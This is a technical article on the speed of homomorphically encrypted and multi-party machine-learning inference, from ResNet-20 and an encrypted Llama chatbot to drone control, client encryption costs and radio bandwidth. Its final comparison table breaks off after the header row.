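Researchers usually compare encrypted image classifiers by running ResNet-20, a twenty-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel color pictures in ten classes such as "truck". *FHEON* took 403 seconds per picture on a CPU and used 20.4 gigabytes of memory. *Cerium* took 1.05 seconds on one A100 (an Nvidia server GPU from 2020), 0.62 on an H100 and 0.456 on the newer B200, with the same accuracy as the unencrypted network. Eight B200s together took 0.298 seconds.

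Much of Cerium's gain over earlier GPU software came from reducing the time spent starting jobs and allocating memory. An HE program consists of a huge number of small jobs, many of which last 5 to 10 microseconds, and the GPU loses time starting each one. Cerium's compiler merges jobs, so a bootstrapping takes 472 of them, compared with 1,490 in Cheddar, an expert-written library. The compiler also assigns memory for every intermediate result in advance, because allocating it during the run more than doubled the running time.

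One B200 would return an answer within the half second the drone had to brake for a branch, with 44 milliseconds to spare before counting the camera and the radio. But the image would be only 32 pixels wide. With a 60-degree lens, each pixel would cover about a metre of the scene at 30 metres, which is too coarse to show the branch.

Larger images need more ciphertexts and more bootstrapping. *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* (2026) reports 37 bootstrappings for ResNet-20, which keeps each layer's data in a single ciphertext. ResNet-18 needs 128 bootstrappings on 64×64-pixel images. *FEnc²* (2026) ran ResNet-18 and MobileNet on a GPU using larger images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. A competing method, Batchwise+, ran out of GPU memory on both networks at every batch size.

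Object detection is harder still. *Orion* (2023) ran YOLO-v1, a detector with 139 million weights, on an encrypted 448 by 448 pixel image, which its developers believed was the largest FHE computation at the time. *Peregrine* (2025) ran YOLO detectors with degree-four activations, whose low degree saves levels. Orion's image has 196 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so if time grew in proportion, a B200 would need about a minute and a half to process it. This is a crude estimate and probably too low, since YOLO-v1 is also a far bigger network than ResNet-20.

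Some useful classifiers are much smaller. *Veil*, a framework its developers used to build a melanoma app, classified one encrypted skin image in 7.32 seconds without a GPU and 2.08 seconds with one, not counting communication time. Only a small "student" network, trained to imitate a larger one, runs under encryption.

### A chatbot at 1.7 tokens per second

On November 30, 2026, the Belgian company Belfort released Bel-0, a public preview of a language model that runs entirely on encrypted data. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights, running on eight B200s. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, reports a speed of about two tokens (words or parts of words) per second, after a wait of up to five seconds for the first. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact figure of 1.7. The service handles one request at a time and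 limits the prompt to 128 tokens and the prompt and answer together to 513. At 1.7 tokens per second, the longest possible answer to a 128-token prompt takes nearly four minutes.

GPU memory limits sequence length. To generate each token, the model uses stored data about all the earlier ones. Under encryption, this data has to stay in GPU memory, and it grows with every token.

*Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B with its original weights. The model is small by the standards of late 2026, but it was not reduced to fit the encryption, so the limit to reduced models that Pindado and colleagues described in January no longer holds.

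Faisal also puts Bel-0's slowdown at about 70 times, far below HEIR's 4,000, but that figure compares Bel-0 with a normal chatbot producing only about 120 tokens per second. Eight B200s running the unencrypted model for many users could produce far more. Even for one user, an ordinary GPU generating one token at a time spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, which leaves its arithmetic units nearly idle, whereas encrypted inference puts them to use.

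Reading a prompt is a fairer test, because the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens together. *Cerium* took 241 seconds on one B200 to read 128 encrypted tokens with Llama-3-8B and produce the first token of the answer. The unencrypted model took 0.02 seconds on the same chip, so encryption made it about 12,000 times slower. The slowdown was about 5,700 times for BERT-Base, a much smaller language model, and only 228 times for ResNet-20. These results suggest that the slowdown grows with model size, although a single tiny picture probably leaves the GPU underused in the unencrypted run, which would make ResNet-20's slowdown look smaller.

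Memory requirements nearly ruled out the larger models. The weights are unencrypted, but the evaluator has to write them as polynomials before multiplying them with ciphertexts, and in that form Llama-3-8B takes up 112 terabytes. Most of this is repetition, because programmers copy the same weights across many slots to save rotations. If the copies repeat at a power-of-two interval, the form of the polynomial that computers use for multiplication also consists of runs of identical numbers. Cerium stores the number in each run only once, which reduces 112 terabytes to 982 gigabytes.

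Other groups have since reduced the time further. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) produced Llama's first token in 25.3 seconds on eight H100s and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 of the model's layers in sequence on one H100 with their open-source system, Themis. A complete run is stronger evidence than an estimate built from measurements of separate modules, such as the end-to-end time in *Cachemir* (2026), because the estimate can miss the time spent moving data between modules.

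### Chips built for the job

Intel has built a chip for HE called Heracles. It grew out of DPRIVE, a program run by the US defense research agency DARPA, according to Intel's *Encrypted Computing*. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it* describes a 197-square-millimetre processor that runs at 1.2 gigahertz, with 48 gigabytes of fast memory and 8,192 arithmetic lanes. It uses up to 176 watts, needs liquid cooling, and plugs into a standard server as an accelerator card. In Intel's tests, it ran seven operations used in HE programs 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Xeon.

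Those speedups are for single operations, and a whole network would gain less. If one percent of a network's running time on the Xeon goes into work that Heracles does no faster, the whole network can run at most 100 times as fast on Heracles.

The same arithmetic limited the speedup from a smaller piece of hardware. The number-theoretic transform (NTT), a procedure for multiplying long polynomials quickly, accounts for about 60 percent of ResNet-20's encrypted running time on a CPU. *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* moved it to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. An infinitely fast FPGA would have made the network at most 2.53 times faster. The actual FPGA made it 2.07 times faster, cutting the running time from 393.9 seconds to 190.8.

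Chips built for ordinary AI can also speed up encrypted inference. *NPUFHE* (2026) ran ResNet-20 on an Ascend, Huawei's AI processor, in 9.87 seconds, compared with 810.70 seconds on a CPU. That is still much slower than Nvidia's GPUs, but a small network for reading handwritten digits took 0.02 seconds, which is fast enough for many deadlines if the task is that simple.

Many of the speeds in the literature are for chips that had not been built when the results were published. *Cerium* compares itself with three designs, CraterLake, ARK and Cinnamon, and notes that their figures come from simulation. Eight B200s roughly match the simulated CraterLake, but are 2.3 times slower than ARK and 4.4 times slower than the largest Cinnamon. *FHECore* (2026) proposes an extra unit inside the A100. Its evaluation recorded programs on a real A100 and replayed them in a simulator, where the new unit's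 instruction took 44 clock cycles instead of 64. The table leaves these designs out because even careful simulations can miss problems with heat, memory or manufacture. It also leaves out Heracles because there is no complete network to time.

The latencies are for a single input. The power figures are manufacturers' ratings for the GPUs and exclude the host computer and cooling. The ratings are up to 400 watts for an A100, 600 for an RTX PRO 6000, 700 for an H100 and 1,000 for a B200.

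| Model | Hardware | Latency | Slowdown | Rated GPU power | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud detector | One CPU thread | 2.02 s | 3,900 | – | Kun |
| Traffic anomaly detector | One CPU thread | 30 s | – | – | Kun |
| Recommender | One CPU thread | 5 min | 30,000 | – | Kun |
| Recommender | One GPU, similar to H100 | 0.5 s | 50 (against a CPU) | about 700 W | Kun |
| Hotword detector | One CPU thread | 20 min | – | – | Kun |
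| ResNet-20 | CPU | 403 s | – | – | *FHEON* |
| ResNet-20 | Ascend NPU | 9.87 s | – | – | *NPUFHE* |
| ResNet-20 | One A100 | 1.05 s | 260 | 400 W | *Cerium* |
| ResNet-20 | One B200 | 0.456 s | 228 | 1,000 W | *Cerium* |
| ResNet-20 | Eight B200s | 0.298 s | 149 (against one B200) | 8,000 W | *Cerium* |
| BERT-Base | Eight H100s | 4.94 s | – | 5,600 W | You and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, first token | Eight B200s | 43 s | 2,150 (against one B200) | 8,000 W | *Cerium* |
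| Llama-3-8B, first token | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s | – | 4,800 W | You and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Bel-0) | Eight B200s | up to 5 s, then 0.6 s per token | 70 (against a normal chatbot) | 8,000 W | De Poorter; Belfort; Faisal |

### One urgent picture

A reported time per image may be an average over a large batch. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2026) reports 8.86 seconds per image for ResNet-20 on a CPU server, averaged over a batch of 512 images that took about 76 minutes and used 99 gigabytes of memory. FHEON takes 403 seconds per image, so processing 512 images one after another would take 57 hours. A hospital with 512 scans to classify overnight would do better with the batch. For one urgent scan, FHEON is better because it takes about seven minutes, while the batch could take 76.

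A CKKS operation takes nearly as long on a few values as on thousands, so batching reduces the time per value. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) measured this for table lookups on four-bit numbers. It performs the lookups in CKKS by building the table into the bootstrapping. On a B200, one lookup took 3.63 milliseconds and a batch of 32,768 took 13.7 milliseconds. For a single lookup, a TFHE library was faster, at about 1 millisecond.

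*DuetFHE* (2026) also uses spare room, in this case inside each CKKS slot. A slot can hold a complex number, which has two parts, but an ordinary network uses only one. DuetFHE puts a second picture in the other part, and it ran ResNet-20 on two pictures 1.97 times faster than the best batched software tested. This wouldn't speed up a drone processing a single urgent frame, because there is no second picture to add.

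Adding GPUs does not speed up a single input much either. Eight B200s classify a picture in 35 percent less time than one, but use five times the energy at their rated power. GPUs that split one ciphertext must keep exchanging pieces of it, which can take longer than the split saves. In tests by You et al., Cerium's bootstrapping ran slower on eight RTX 5090s, consumer cards with slower connections, than on four. Large models have more independent work to divide among GPUs, and Llama's first token came 3.7 times sooner on eight H100s than on one.

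### Is it getting seven times faster every year?

According to *Real-Time FHE Applications and the Era of Encrypted AI* (2026), a talk at the Real World Crypto conference, FHE has improved sevenfold a year since 2011, even without custom hardware.

ResNet-20 is a convenient check on progress because researchers have timed it on single pictures for years. Njungle and colleagues list CPU results of 2,271 seconds in 2022, 255 in 2023 and 331 in 2024. FHEON took 403 seconds in 2025, and the CPU runs in the 2026 FPGA study took 394. The time fell about ninefold between 2022 and 2023, but none of these later results beat 255 seconds. The machines differ, and some of the later work accepted longer run times to save memory, but a sevenfold yearly gain would still have been visible, since it would have cut the 2,271 seconds to 0.95 by 2026.

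Cerium takes 1.05 seconds on a single A100, almost exactly what the rule predicts. The speedup came from programmers moving the work from CPUs to GPUs, which can only happen once, and then learning to use the GPUs properly. It didn't come from newer chips, since the A100 was already on sale in 2022.

The second is still making language models faster. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) reported 134 seconds for Llama-3-8B in the first version of the Cerium paper. The 2026 version reports 43 seconds, and You and colleagues' best time is 21.6 seconds, about a sixth of the original. BERT-Base on one A100 went from 602 seconds to 24.6 with the same encrypted algorithm and better software. The claim of a sevenfold speedup each year is therefore believable for large models on GPUs in the recent past, but it is a poor basis for predicting how fast encrypted inference will run on a small CPU in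 2028.

Bootstrapping is improving much more slowly. On one H100 it takes 23 milliseconds with Cheddar, 19.5 with Cerium and 18.8 with TurboFHE, though the settings are not identical. Cerium's record is 7.5 milliseconds, on eight B200s. The version of ResNet-20 that NPUFHE runs needs 19 bootstrappings, which at that speed would take 142 milliseconds in sequence, not counting the network's own arithmetic. Better scheduling cannot remove that delay, so reducing it requires faster bootstrapping or a network trained to need less of it.

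## Can a fielded device meet a real-time deadline with homomorphic encryption?

A fielded device can meet a real-time deadline with homomorphic encryption if the encrypted part of the calculation is very small, such as a linear flight controller or the last layer of a classifier. Nobody appears to have done this with a whole object detector, either on the device or through a nearby server.

Deadlines range from about a millisecond to a few hours. An autopilot typically corrects a small drone's motors every 1 to 4 milliseconds. Trieu and colleagues give 50 milliseconds as an example of a strict limit for autonomous vehicles, which have to detect objects and avoid obstacles. *Privacy at your Fingertips* (Aikata, Krieger and Sinha Roy, 2026) puts the limit for live conference audio at about a quarter of a second. *Encrypted KNN Implementation on Distributed Edge Device Network* (Reddy, Meel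 and Chatterjee, 2024) recommends its encrypted classifier for jobs whose results can wait a few hours.

| Task | Deadline | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting a drone's motors | 1–4 ms | 250 to 1,000 corrections per second |
| Keeping up with video at 30 frames per second | 33 ms | Time until the next frame |
| Detecting objects from a self-driving car | 50 ms | Trieu and colleagues |
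| Keeping up with video at 10 frames per second | 100 ms | Time until the next frame |
| Mixing voices in a conference call | 250 ms | Aikata and colleagues |
| Braking for a branch at 15 metres per second | 500 ms | Stopping distance, with the branch visible at 30 metres |
| Waking up at a spoken phrase | About 1 s | A guess at how long people will wait |
| Checking every heartbeat | 1 s | A pulse of 60 beats per minute |
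| Analysing the day's recordings | A few hours | Reddy, Meel and Chatterjee |

### The device as evaluator

A device that acts as the evaluator can leave the secret key at the base, but its small processor has to do the homomorphic computation, which is the slowest part of the work.

In one recent study, small computers appear to have run encrypted inference fast enough for real-time use. *Privacy-Preserving Covert Communication Using Encrypted Wearable Gesture Recognition* (Heya and Arefin, 2026) describes a network trained to identify which of four letters a smartwatch wearer is drawing in the air. The network has three layers and about 45,000 weights, and its input is 96 numbers that summarize the motion. On encrypted data, it took 46 milliseconds per gesture on a Jetson Orin Nano, a current Nvidia board with 8 gigabytes of memory, and 172 milliseconds on an older Jetson Nano with 2 gigabytes.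 On unencrypted data, it took 0.3 and 0.4 milliseconds, respectively. On the Orin Nano, it recognized 92.6 percent of gestures with encryption and 94.4 percent without.

Heya and Arefin call the network homomorphic, but they ran it in CrypTen, a library from Meta that relies mainly on multi-party computation (MPC). The parties can compare numbers by exchanging messages, so the network could use an exact activation instead of a polynomial. The 46 milliseconds is therefore a measurement of MPC, and a board running the same network under homomorphic encryption would probably take much longer. If all of the parties' shares are on one board, a captor can add them up and read the data.

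Reddy, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *FHEMaLe*, ran homomorphic encryption on small boards. They found a single board too limited, so they divided the work among eleven Raspberry Pis, using TFHE. One prediction took 4.15 minutes with a support vector machine, which compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Logistic regression, a similar method that gives a probability, took 7.8 minutes. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the stored examples most like the new one, took 37 minutes because it has to make many comparisons under encryption. All three are much simpler than an object detector.

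They also ran a neural network, but on a Xeon workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory. It took 57 seconds under CKKS and 66 minutes under TFHE. CKKS, the faster scheme, is the one Reddy and colleagues ruled out for small boards, because in their tests it used 107 megabytes for each 16-bit number, compared with 0.064 megabytes for TFHE. At that rate, 37 numbers would fill a 4-gigabyte Raspberry Pi. The comparison seems to give each number its own CKKS ciphertext when thousands could share one, which would overstate the memory CKKS needs. But packing numbers together would not make an image classifier fit on a small board. FHEON packs its data and still needed 20.4 gigabytes for ResNet-20, more than twice what the Orin Nano has.

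A battery would also limit what the cluster could do in the field. Trieu and colleagues list a maximum of 10 watts for a Raspberry Pi 5. If each board drew that much, one support vector prediction would use 7.6 watt-hours and one nearest-neighbour prediction would use 68 watt-hours. The battery of a quarter-kilogram camera drone holds about 18 watt-hours.

None of these HE results meets any deadline in the table except the overnight one. An earlier cluster of six boards took about 1.2 hours to classify one breast cancer record by the nearest-neighbour method, so it could process six or seven records in a night. Even the server thread that Kun tested was far too slow for a wake phrase.

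### A server nearby

A device acting as a client can leave most of this work to a stronger computer nearby. Trieu and colleagues tested this with a 16-core desktop as the edge server and three kinds of small board as the devices. One task was to classify single heartbeats, each recorded as 140 measurements from a patient with severe heart failure. They used TFHE and rounded the networks' numbers to four bits.

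On real hardware, AlexNet, the largest of the three networks tested, took 664 seconds per heartbeat, and encrypting the input took another 5 seconds. The average response time of 3,102 seconds, nearly 52 minutes, also includes 2,433 seconds of waiting in a simulated queue, with 70 people sharing four servers and twelve devices. It excludes the time needed to send the ciphertexts.

The energy figure is also simulated. Trieu and colleagues estimated 20 watt-hours per AlexNet inference, using a model that assumes a computer's power use rises linearly with its workload. On that estimate, processing one heartbeat would use up the small camera drone's battery, although an edge server may well have mains power. The same network with differential privacy, which runs on unencrypted data, used 0.0011 watt-hours.

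The HE slowdown in these timings is larger than the thousandfold slowdown in the paper's summary. For AlexNet, encrypted inference took 664 seconds, while inference with differential privacy took 44 milliseconds, a 15,000-fold difference. At that rate, an object detector that needs 20 milliseconds would need five minutes.

These results also contradict a claim in the paper's discussion. Trieu and colleagues write that smaller models, rounding to four to six bits, and a powerful edge server can bring encrypted inference under 50 milliseconds for autonomous vehicles. But the test already used an edge server and four-bit rounding, and AlexNet took 13,000 times that long. Encrypting the input alone took a hundred times the limit. Six-bit rounding would be slower still, since on another dataset it made AlexNet seven to nine times slower than four-bit rounding did. Even without encryption, AlexNet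 took 58.5 milliseconds per heartbeat on the edge server.

A smaller model helps. In the simulation, LeNet-5, a network with two convolutional layers, ran about eleven times faster than AlexNet and used an eighteenth of the energy. That speedup suggests an inference time of 40 to 60 seconds. Without encryption, LeNet-5 classified 93.1 percent of heartbeats correctly, compared with 95.8 percent for AlexNet. For a monitor that has to run under HE, losing less than three percentage points of accuracy would be a good trade for the gains in speed and energy use.

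Neither network could check every heartbeat as it happens or work through a day's beats overnight. A heart beating 60 times a minute produces 86,400 beats a day, which AlexNet would take 1.8 years to classify one after another. It could classify 43 in an eight-hour night. A hospital could use it only if the monitor first picked out the suspicious beats, and the monitor would have to do that on unencrypted data.

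### Encrypting only the last layer

*PRICE* (Nguyen, Manh and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a video deadline. Its system classifies a photograph in 57 milliseconds, about 17 images a second, using a Jetson Orin with 64 gigabytes of memory and a desktop computer that stands in for the cloud. The times are all measured, and they are split almost equally between the Jetson, the network and the cloud. With a larger neural network and 1,000 possible labels, the total rises to 185 milliseconds.

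The system is fast because it encrypts very little of the calculation. The Jetson receives the image unencrypted and runs every layer of the network except the last. It then encrypts the resulting 512 numbers and sends them to the cloud, which multiplies them by the weights of the final layer and returns an encrypted score for each label. The Jetson decrypts the scores. This takes one level of CKKS and no bootstrapping.

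For ten labels, the final layer takes 5,120 multiplications, which the Jetson could do on unencrypted data in well under a millisecond. Running that layer encrypted in the cloud therefore adds 37 milliseconds without saving the Jetson any noticeable work. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the Jetson is inside a hospital or company and serves many phones, and that the operator trusts it but not the cloud. On a drone, the same Jetson would hold the image, nearly all of the network and the secret key, and a captor would have all three.

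### What encryption costs the client

Even if a server runs the whole neural network, the device has to encrypt the input and decrypt the result. On a laptop processor, Aikata and colleagues measured 204 milliseconds for one encryption and 41 milliseconds for one decryption, with ciphertexts large enough for the server to bootstrap. Extrapolating from a software library's timings for smaller ciphertexts, they estimate that encryption would take 12 seconds on a Cortex-A7, a small processor for connected devices, and 58 seconds on a Cortex-M4, a microcontroller common in wearables.

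Most of the client's encryption work is unnecessary. A CKKS client normally encrypts its data at the highest level, where the ciphertext has a part for each prime in the modulus. Aikata and colleagues encrypt at the lowest level instead, with a single prime. The server must bootstrap this ciphertext before multiplying it, but can then compute as usual. Encrypting at the lowest level shrinks the ciphertext from 28 megabytes to 0.98, and the client does arithmetic for only one prime.

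Aikata and colleagues make a second saving by leaving out the Fourier transform that a CKKS client uses to put numbers into slots. The transform works on fractional numbers and is slow on microcontrollers that lack the circuits for it. The server would then have to do it under encryption, but bootstrapping normally begins with the reverse transform, so the two cancel and the server can skip both. The server needs at most two extra bootstrappings in all.

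Encryption on the laptop fell to 28 milliseconds and decryption to 14. The estimates for the small processors fell to 0.75 seconds on the Cortex-A7 and 4.5 seconds on the Cortex-M4. On a low-cost FPGA, the same method took 3.78 milliseconds to encrypt and 2.64 to decrypt, so encryption fits within the 33 milliseconds between video frames. A dedicated chip, which so far exists only as a design, would take 0.70 and 0.49 milliseconds. *ABC-FHE* (Yune, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes another client-side accelerator for ciphertexts of this kind.

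A wearable heart monitor with a Cortex-M4 has a harder time meeting a deadline. One ciphertext holds 234 heartbeats, or nearly four minutes of data, and takes 4.5 seconds to encrypt. The processor can easily keep up at that rate, but a monitor that waits to fill each ciphertext sounds the alarm up to four minutes late. If it encrypts each beat separately, it needs 4.5 seconds of work for every second of heartbeat, so it falls further behind with each beat.

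### Getting the frame across the radio link

Take a grayscale picture of 128 by 128 pixels. Its 16,384 pixels exactly fill the 6.6-megabyte ciphertext with twenty primes from the earlier example. At ten frames per second, the radio link has to carry

52.4 megabits × 10 = 524 megabits per second.

At 1 megabit per second, a realistic rate for a long-range drone radio, one frame takes 52 seconds to send. The 57 ciphertexts of a 640 by 480 pixel color frame would take 50 minutes. Compression, which lets ordinary video fit in so little bandwidth, doesn't help here. If the camera compressed the picture before encrypting it, the server would have to decompress it under encryption. The ciphertext itself can't be compressed because it looks like random numbers.

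Sending the lowest-level ciphertext reduces the 52 seconds to about 8. The device can also halve the ciphertext's size by encrypting with the secret key rather than the public one. Half of the ciphertext is then a list of random numbers (the *a* in the toy scheme) generated from a short seed. The device can send the seed instead of the list, and the server can regenerate the list from it.

Hybrid homomorphic encryption reduces the upload much further. The device encrypts the picture with an ordinary lightweight cipher, whose ciphertexts are no larger than the data, and the server converts them into HE ciphertexts. The cipher turns a short key into a long list of random-looking numbers, the keystream, and adds one of them to each pixel. If a pixel is 200 and its keystream number is 90, the device sends their sum modulo 256, which is 34. The server has only an HE encryption of the cipher's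 key, which the device sent once at the start. It uses this to run the cipher under encryption, obtains an encrypted 90, and subtracts that from 34, again modulo 256, to get an encrypted 200.

The table compares these ways of sending the small grayscale frame.

| How the device encrypts the frame | Size | Link for 10 frames per second | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Extra work for the server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
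| HE with twenty primes | 52.4 Mbit | 524 Mbit/s | 52 s | None |
| HE with one prime (Aikata and colleagues) | 7.9 Mbit | 79 Mbit/s | 7.9 s | One or two bootstrappings |
| Hybrid, one 32-bit word per pixel | 0.52 Mbit | 5.2 Mbit/s | 0.52 s | Running the cipher under HE |
| Hybrid, one byte per pixel | 0.13 Mbit | 1.3 Mbit/s | 0.13 s | 87 to 123 bootstrappings with AES |

*HHEML* (Chan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the format in the third row. It implements the Pasta cipher on an FPGA that draws 1.5 watts. Pasta's designers made it for this purpose, using mostly additions and a few multiplications, which HE handles well. Preparing a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit took 6.5 milliseconds on the device, compared with 356 milliseconds in software, and the encrypted picture takes up about 3 kilobytes.

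This shifts work to the server, which in the same experiment needed 9,397.5 seconds, more than two and a half hours, to convert the data into HE ciphertexts and then 55 seconds to run the network. Chan and colleagues do not state how many pictures those times cover. If it was a thousand, the conversion still took over 9 seconds per picture. Even before they added the FPGA, their client needed about a third of a second while their server needed hours, yet they conclude that the main bottleneck in hybrid systems is on the client's side.

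Faster servers would shorten the conversion. According to Aikata and colleagues, converting data encrypted with AES, the standard cipher for ordinary traffic, takes 87 to 123 bootstrappings for anything up to 512 kilobytes. One bootstrapping takes about 19 milliseconds on an H100, so the conversion would take 1.7 to 2.3 seconds if the GPU did them in sequence. That exceeds the half-second limit for the branch before the detector has started. Splitting the conversion among several GPUs might reduce that time.

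A hybrid scheme does not shrink the reply either. The server returns an HE ciphertext, which in Aikata and colleagues' design takes up 0.98 megabytes however short the message is. Even a one-word reply such as "truck" would take nearly 8 seconds to arrive over the 1-megabit-per-second link. The server can move a short result into a smaller ciphertext before sending it, and would have to do so on a slow link.

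The best choice therefore depends on the radio. With a slow radio, a hybrid scheme is the only way to send a picture in under a second, but it means a longer wait at the server. With a fast one, the lowest-level HE ciphertext is better. Aikata and colleagues assume that a 5G connection carries 100 to 900 megabits per second, and calculate that a device could send 6 grayscale frames of 640 by 480 pixels per second at the lowest speed and 56 at the highest. Those rates are optimistic because they depend on packing about seven pixels into each slot, and a server would have to separate the pixels under encryption before a detector could use the picture.

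Suppose the drone that has half a second to brake encrypts an image only 32 pixels wide on the FPGA and sends it to a server with one B200. The server spends about 15 milliseconds on extra bootstrapping, then runs ResNet-20 in 456 milliseconds. At 100 megabits per second, the ciphertexts take 79 milliseconds in each direction and the whole trip takes about 635 milliseconds, which is too long. At 900 megabits per second, the trip takes about 495 milliseconds, which leaves 5 milliseconds for the camera, the delays of the radio network and the command to brake.

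### Flying on encrypted commands

Engineers have met tighter deadlines than these with encrypted linear controllers. A controller turns sensor readings into motor commands, and the simplest kind does it by multiplication and addition alone:

*u* = *Kx*.

Here *x* is a list of twelve numbers describing the drone's motion (its position, speed, tilt and rate of turn, each in three directions). *u* is a list of four motor commands, and *K* is a table of 48 fixed numbers called gains. The drone encrypts *x* and sends it to a computer on the ground. That computer works out *u* without being able to read *x* or *u*, and the drone decrypts the answer.

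The toy scheme shows why this takes little computation. The pair (37, 386) encrypts 2 under the secret 5. To multiply the encrypted number by a gain of 3, the evaluator multiplies both parts by 3 and keeps the last three digits, which gives (111, 158). The drone computes 158 − 111·5 = −397, which is 603 modulo 1000, and rounds to 6. The noise grows only from 1 to 3. The evaluator never multiplies two ciphertexts, so no *s*² appears and it needs no evaluation keys. It can also start from fresh ciphertexts at every correction, so it never has to bootstrap.

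ResNet-20, by comparison, performs about 41 million multiplications per picture, but their number matters less than the activations between layers. Without activations, the twenty layers of multiplying and adding would collapse into a single table of weights, which an evaluator could apply in one step, as it does with *K*. But the network could then do no more than a one-layer network. Activations make a deep network useful, but they also use up levels and force the evaluator to bootstrap.

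Cheon, Han and colleagues demonstrated encrypted control on a real drone in *Toward a Secure Drone System: Flying With Real-Time Homomorphic Authenticated Encryption* (2018). The controller ran on a ground station that had no decryption key, so an intruder there could not read the drone's sensor data or the commands.

"Authenticated" means that the scheme also protects against tampering, which encrypted control needs more than encrypted inference does. Anyone who can reach a homomorphic ciphertext can change the number inside it. An attacker on the radio link could triple a thrust command without knowing its value, just as the evaluator tripled the 2. The scheme therefore attaches a tag that remains valid only if the ground station has performed the agreed calculation, and the drone can reject a command whose tag is wrong.

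Controllers with a memory are harder to encrypt. Many controllers keep a running estimate of wind or sensor error, and at each step multiply the old estimate by a fraction such as 0.9 before adding the new reading. The evaluator has to write 0.9 as 9 with a scale of 10, so the scale grows tenfold with every step. After 20 steps, which take less than a tenth of a second at 250 corrections per second, the scale has grown by a factor of 10²⁰, and it soon no longer fits under the modulus. The drone can decrypt the estimate, round it and send it back encrypted at each step, but this adds traffic. Designers can instead rewrite the controller so that it multiplies its memory only by whole numbers, which leave the scale unchanged.

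A linear controller can hold a drone on course from its GPS and gyroscope readings, but it cannot find a branch in a camera image. The drone also has to decrypt every command itself, so it must carry the secret key, and anyone who captures the drone can get it.

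## Does splitting the work between several computers make it faster?

Splitting the work makes encrypted inference much faster when the computers share a fast local network, but can make it slower when they are far apart. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compared both cases on ResNet-20 using the same type of GPU. One picture took 1.7 seconds under homomorphic encryption. Under multi-party computation (MPC) between two computers, it took 0.024 seconds when the network round trip was 0.02 milliseconds, and 6.9 seconds when it was 70 milliseconds.

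### Calculating with shares

All arithmetic here is modulo 1000, as in the toy encryption scheme. To split the number 2 between computers A and B, the owner gives A a random number, 731, and gives B 271, which brings the total to 2 (731 + 271 = 1002). Each share on its own is a random number, so it reveals nothing about the 2. The owner splits 3 in the same way, into 415 and 588.

To add the two secrets, each computer adds its own shares. A gets 146 and B gets 859, which make 1005, or 5. To multiply the 2 by a known weight of 4, each computer multiplies its share by 4. A gets 924 and B gets 84, which make 1008, or 8. If both computers know the weights, they can do these steps without exchanging messages, so a layer of multiplications and additions takes little more time than it would on ordinary numbers. Additive sharing has no noise and no secret key. It also doesn't depend on lattices,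 so the new attacks on Ring-LWE don't affect it.

Multiplying two shared numbers is harder. The product includes 731 times 588, and A holds one factor while B holds the other. The usual solution is a multiplication triple, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. A trusted dealer prepares and shares the triple in advance.

| Number | A's share | B's share | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
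| *x* | 731 | 271 | 2 |
| *y* | 415 | 588 | 3 |
| *a* | 806 | 200 | 6 |
| *b* | 350 | 659 | 9 |
| *c* | 120 | 934 | 54 |

Each computer subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of *y*, and sends the results to the other. Both now know that *x* − *a* = −4 and *y* − *b* = −6, which tells them nothing about *x* and *y* because *a* and *b* are random. They then use the identity

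*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)·*b* + (*y* − *b*)·*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*).

A computes 120 − 4·350 − 6·806 + 24 = −6092, which is 908 modulo 1000. B leaves out the 24, since only one of them should add it, and gets 934 − 4·659 − 6·200 = −2902, which is 98 modulo 1000. Their shares add up to 1006, which is 6 modulo 1000, the right answer.

A triple can safely be used only once, because if the computers used the same *a* for another secret *x′*, the two published differences would reveal *x* − *x′*. The dealer also has to erase its copy, because anyone who knows that *a* is 6 and has seen the published −4 can work out that *x* is 2.

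### Waiting for messages

An activation such as ReLU depends on whether a number is negative, and one share alone does not show this. If A holds 731, the secret is 2 when B holds 271 and −2 when B holds 267.

Older protocols work out the sign of *x* one bit at a time, with messages at every step. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster method called function secret sharing. The dealer gives the computers shares of a random mask *r* and a pair of keys that let them compare a public number with *r* without learning *r*. The computers reveal to each other *x* + *r*, which looks random, and each applies its key to that number. This gives them shares of a bit that records the sign of *x*. Converting these into ordinary shares takes a second exchange of messages, and multiplying the bit by *x* takes a third.

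Every activation in a layer can go through these steps together, so a layer takes three rounds of messages however wide it is. Pentyala and colleagues' whole network takes 37 rounds, compared with 1,549 for the bit-by-bit method. They estimate the total time as

*T* ≈ computing time + *R*·τ + *S*/*B*,

where *R* is the number of rounds, τ is the delay in each, *S* is the amount of data sent and *B* is the bandwidth. With 50 rounds of 40 milliseconds, the middle term alone is 2 seconds, and neither faster processors nor more bandwidth can reduce it. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) uses a 40-millisecond round trip to simulate a long-distance network. If both computers send at the same moment, a round takes only half a round trip, which lowers the limit to 1 second. That is still twice what the drone had to brake for a branch.

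The figures from Huang and colleagues show the same limit on larger networks. The MPC times below are for a bandwidth of 1 gigabyte per second and exclude the dealer's preparation time. The researchers ran both parties on one machine and calculated the network delays from the number and size of the messages.

| Model | MPC, 0.02 ms round trip | MPC, 70 ms round trip | HE, one GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
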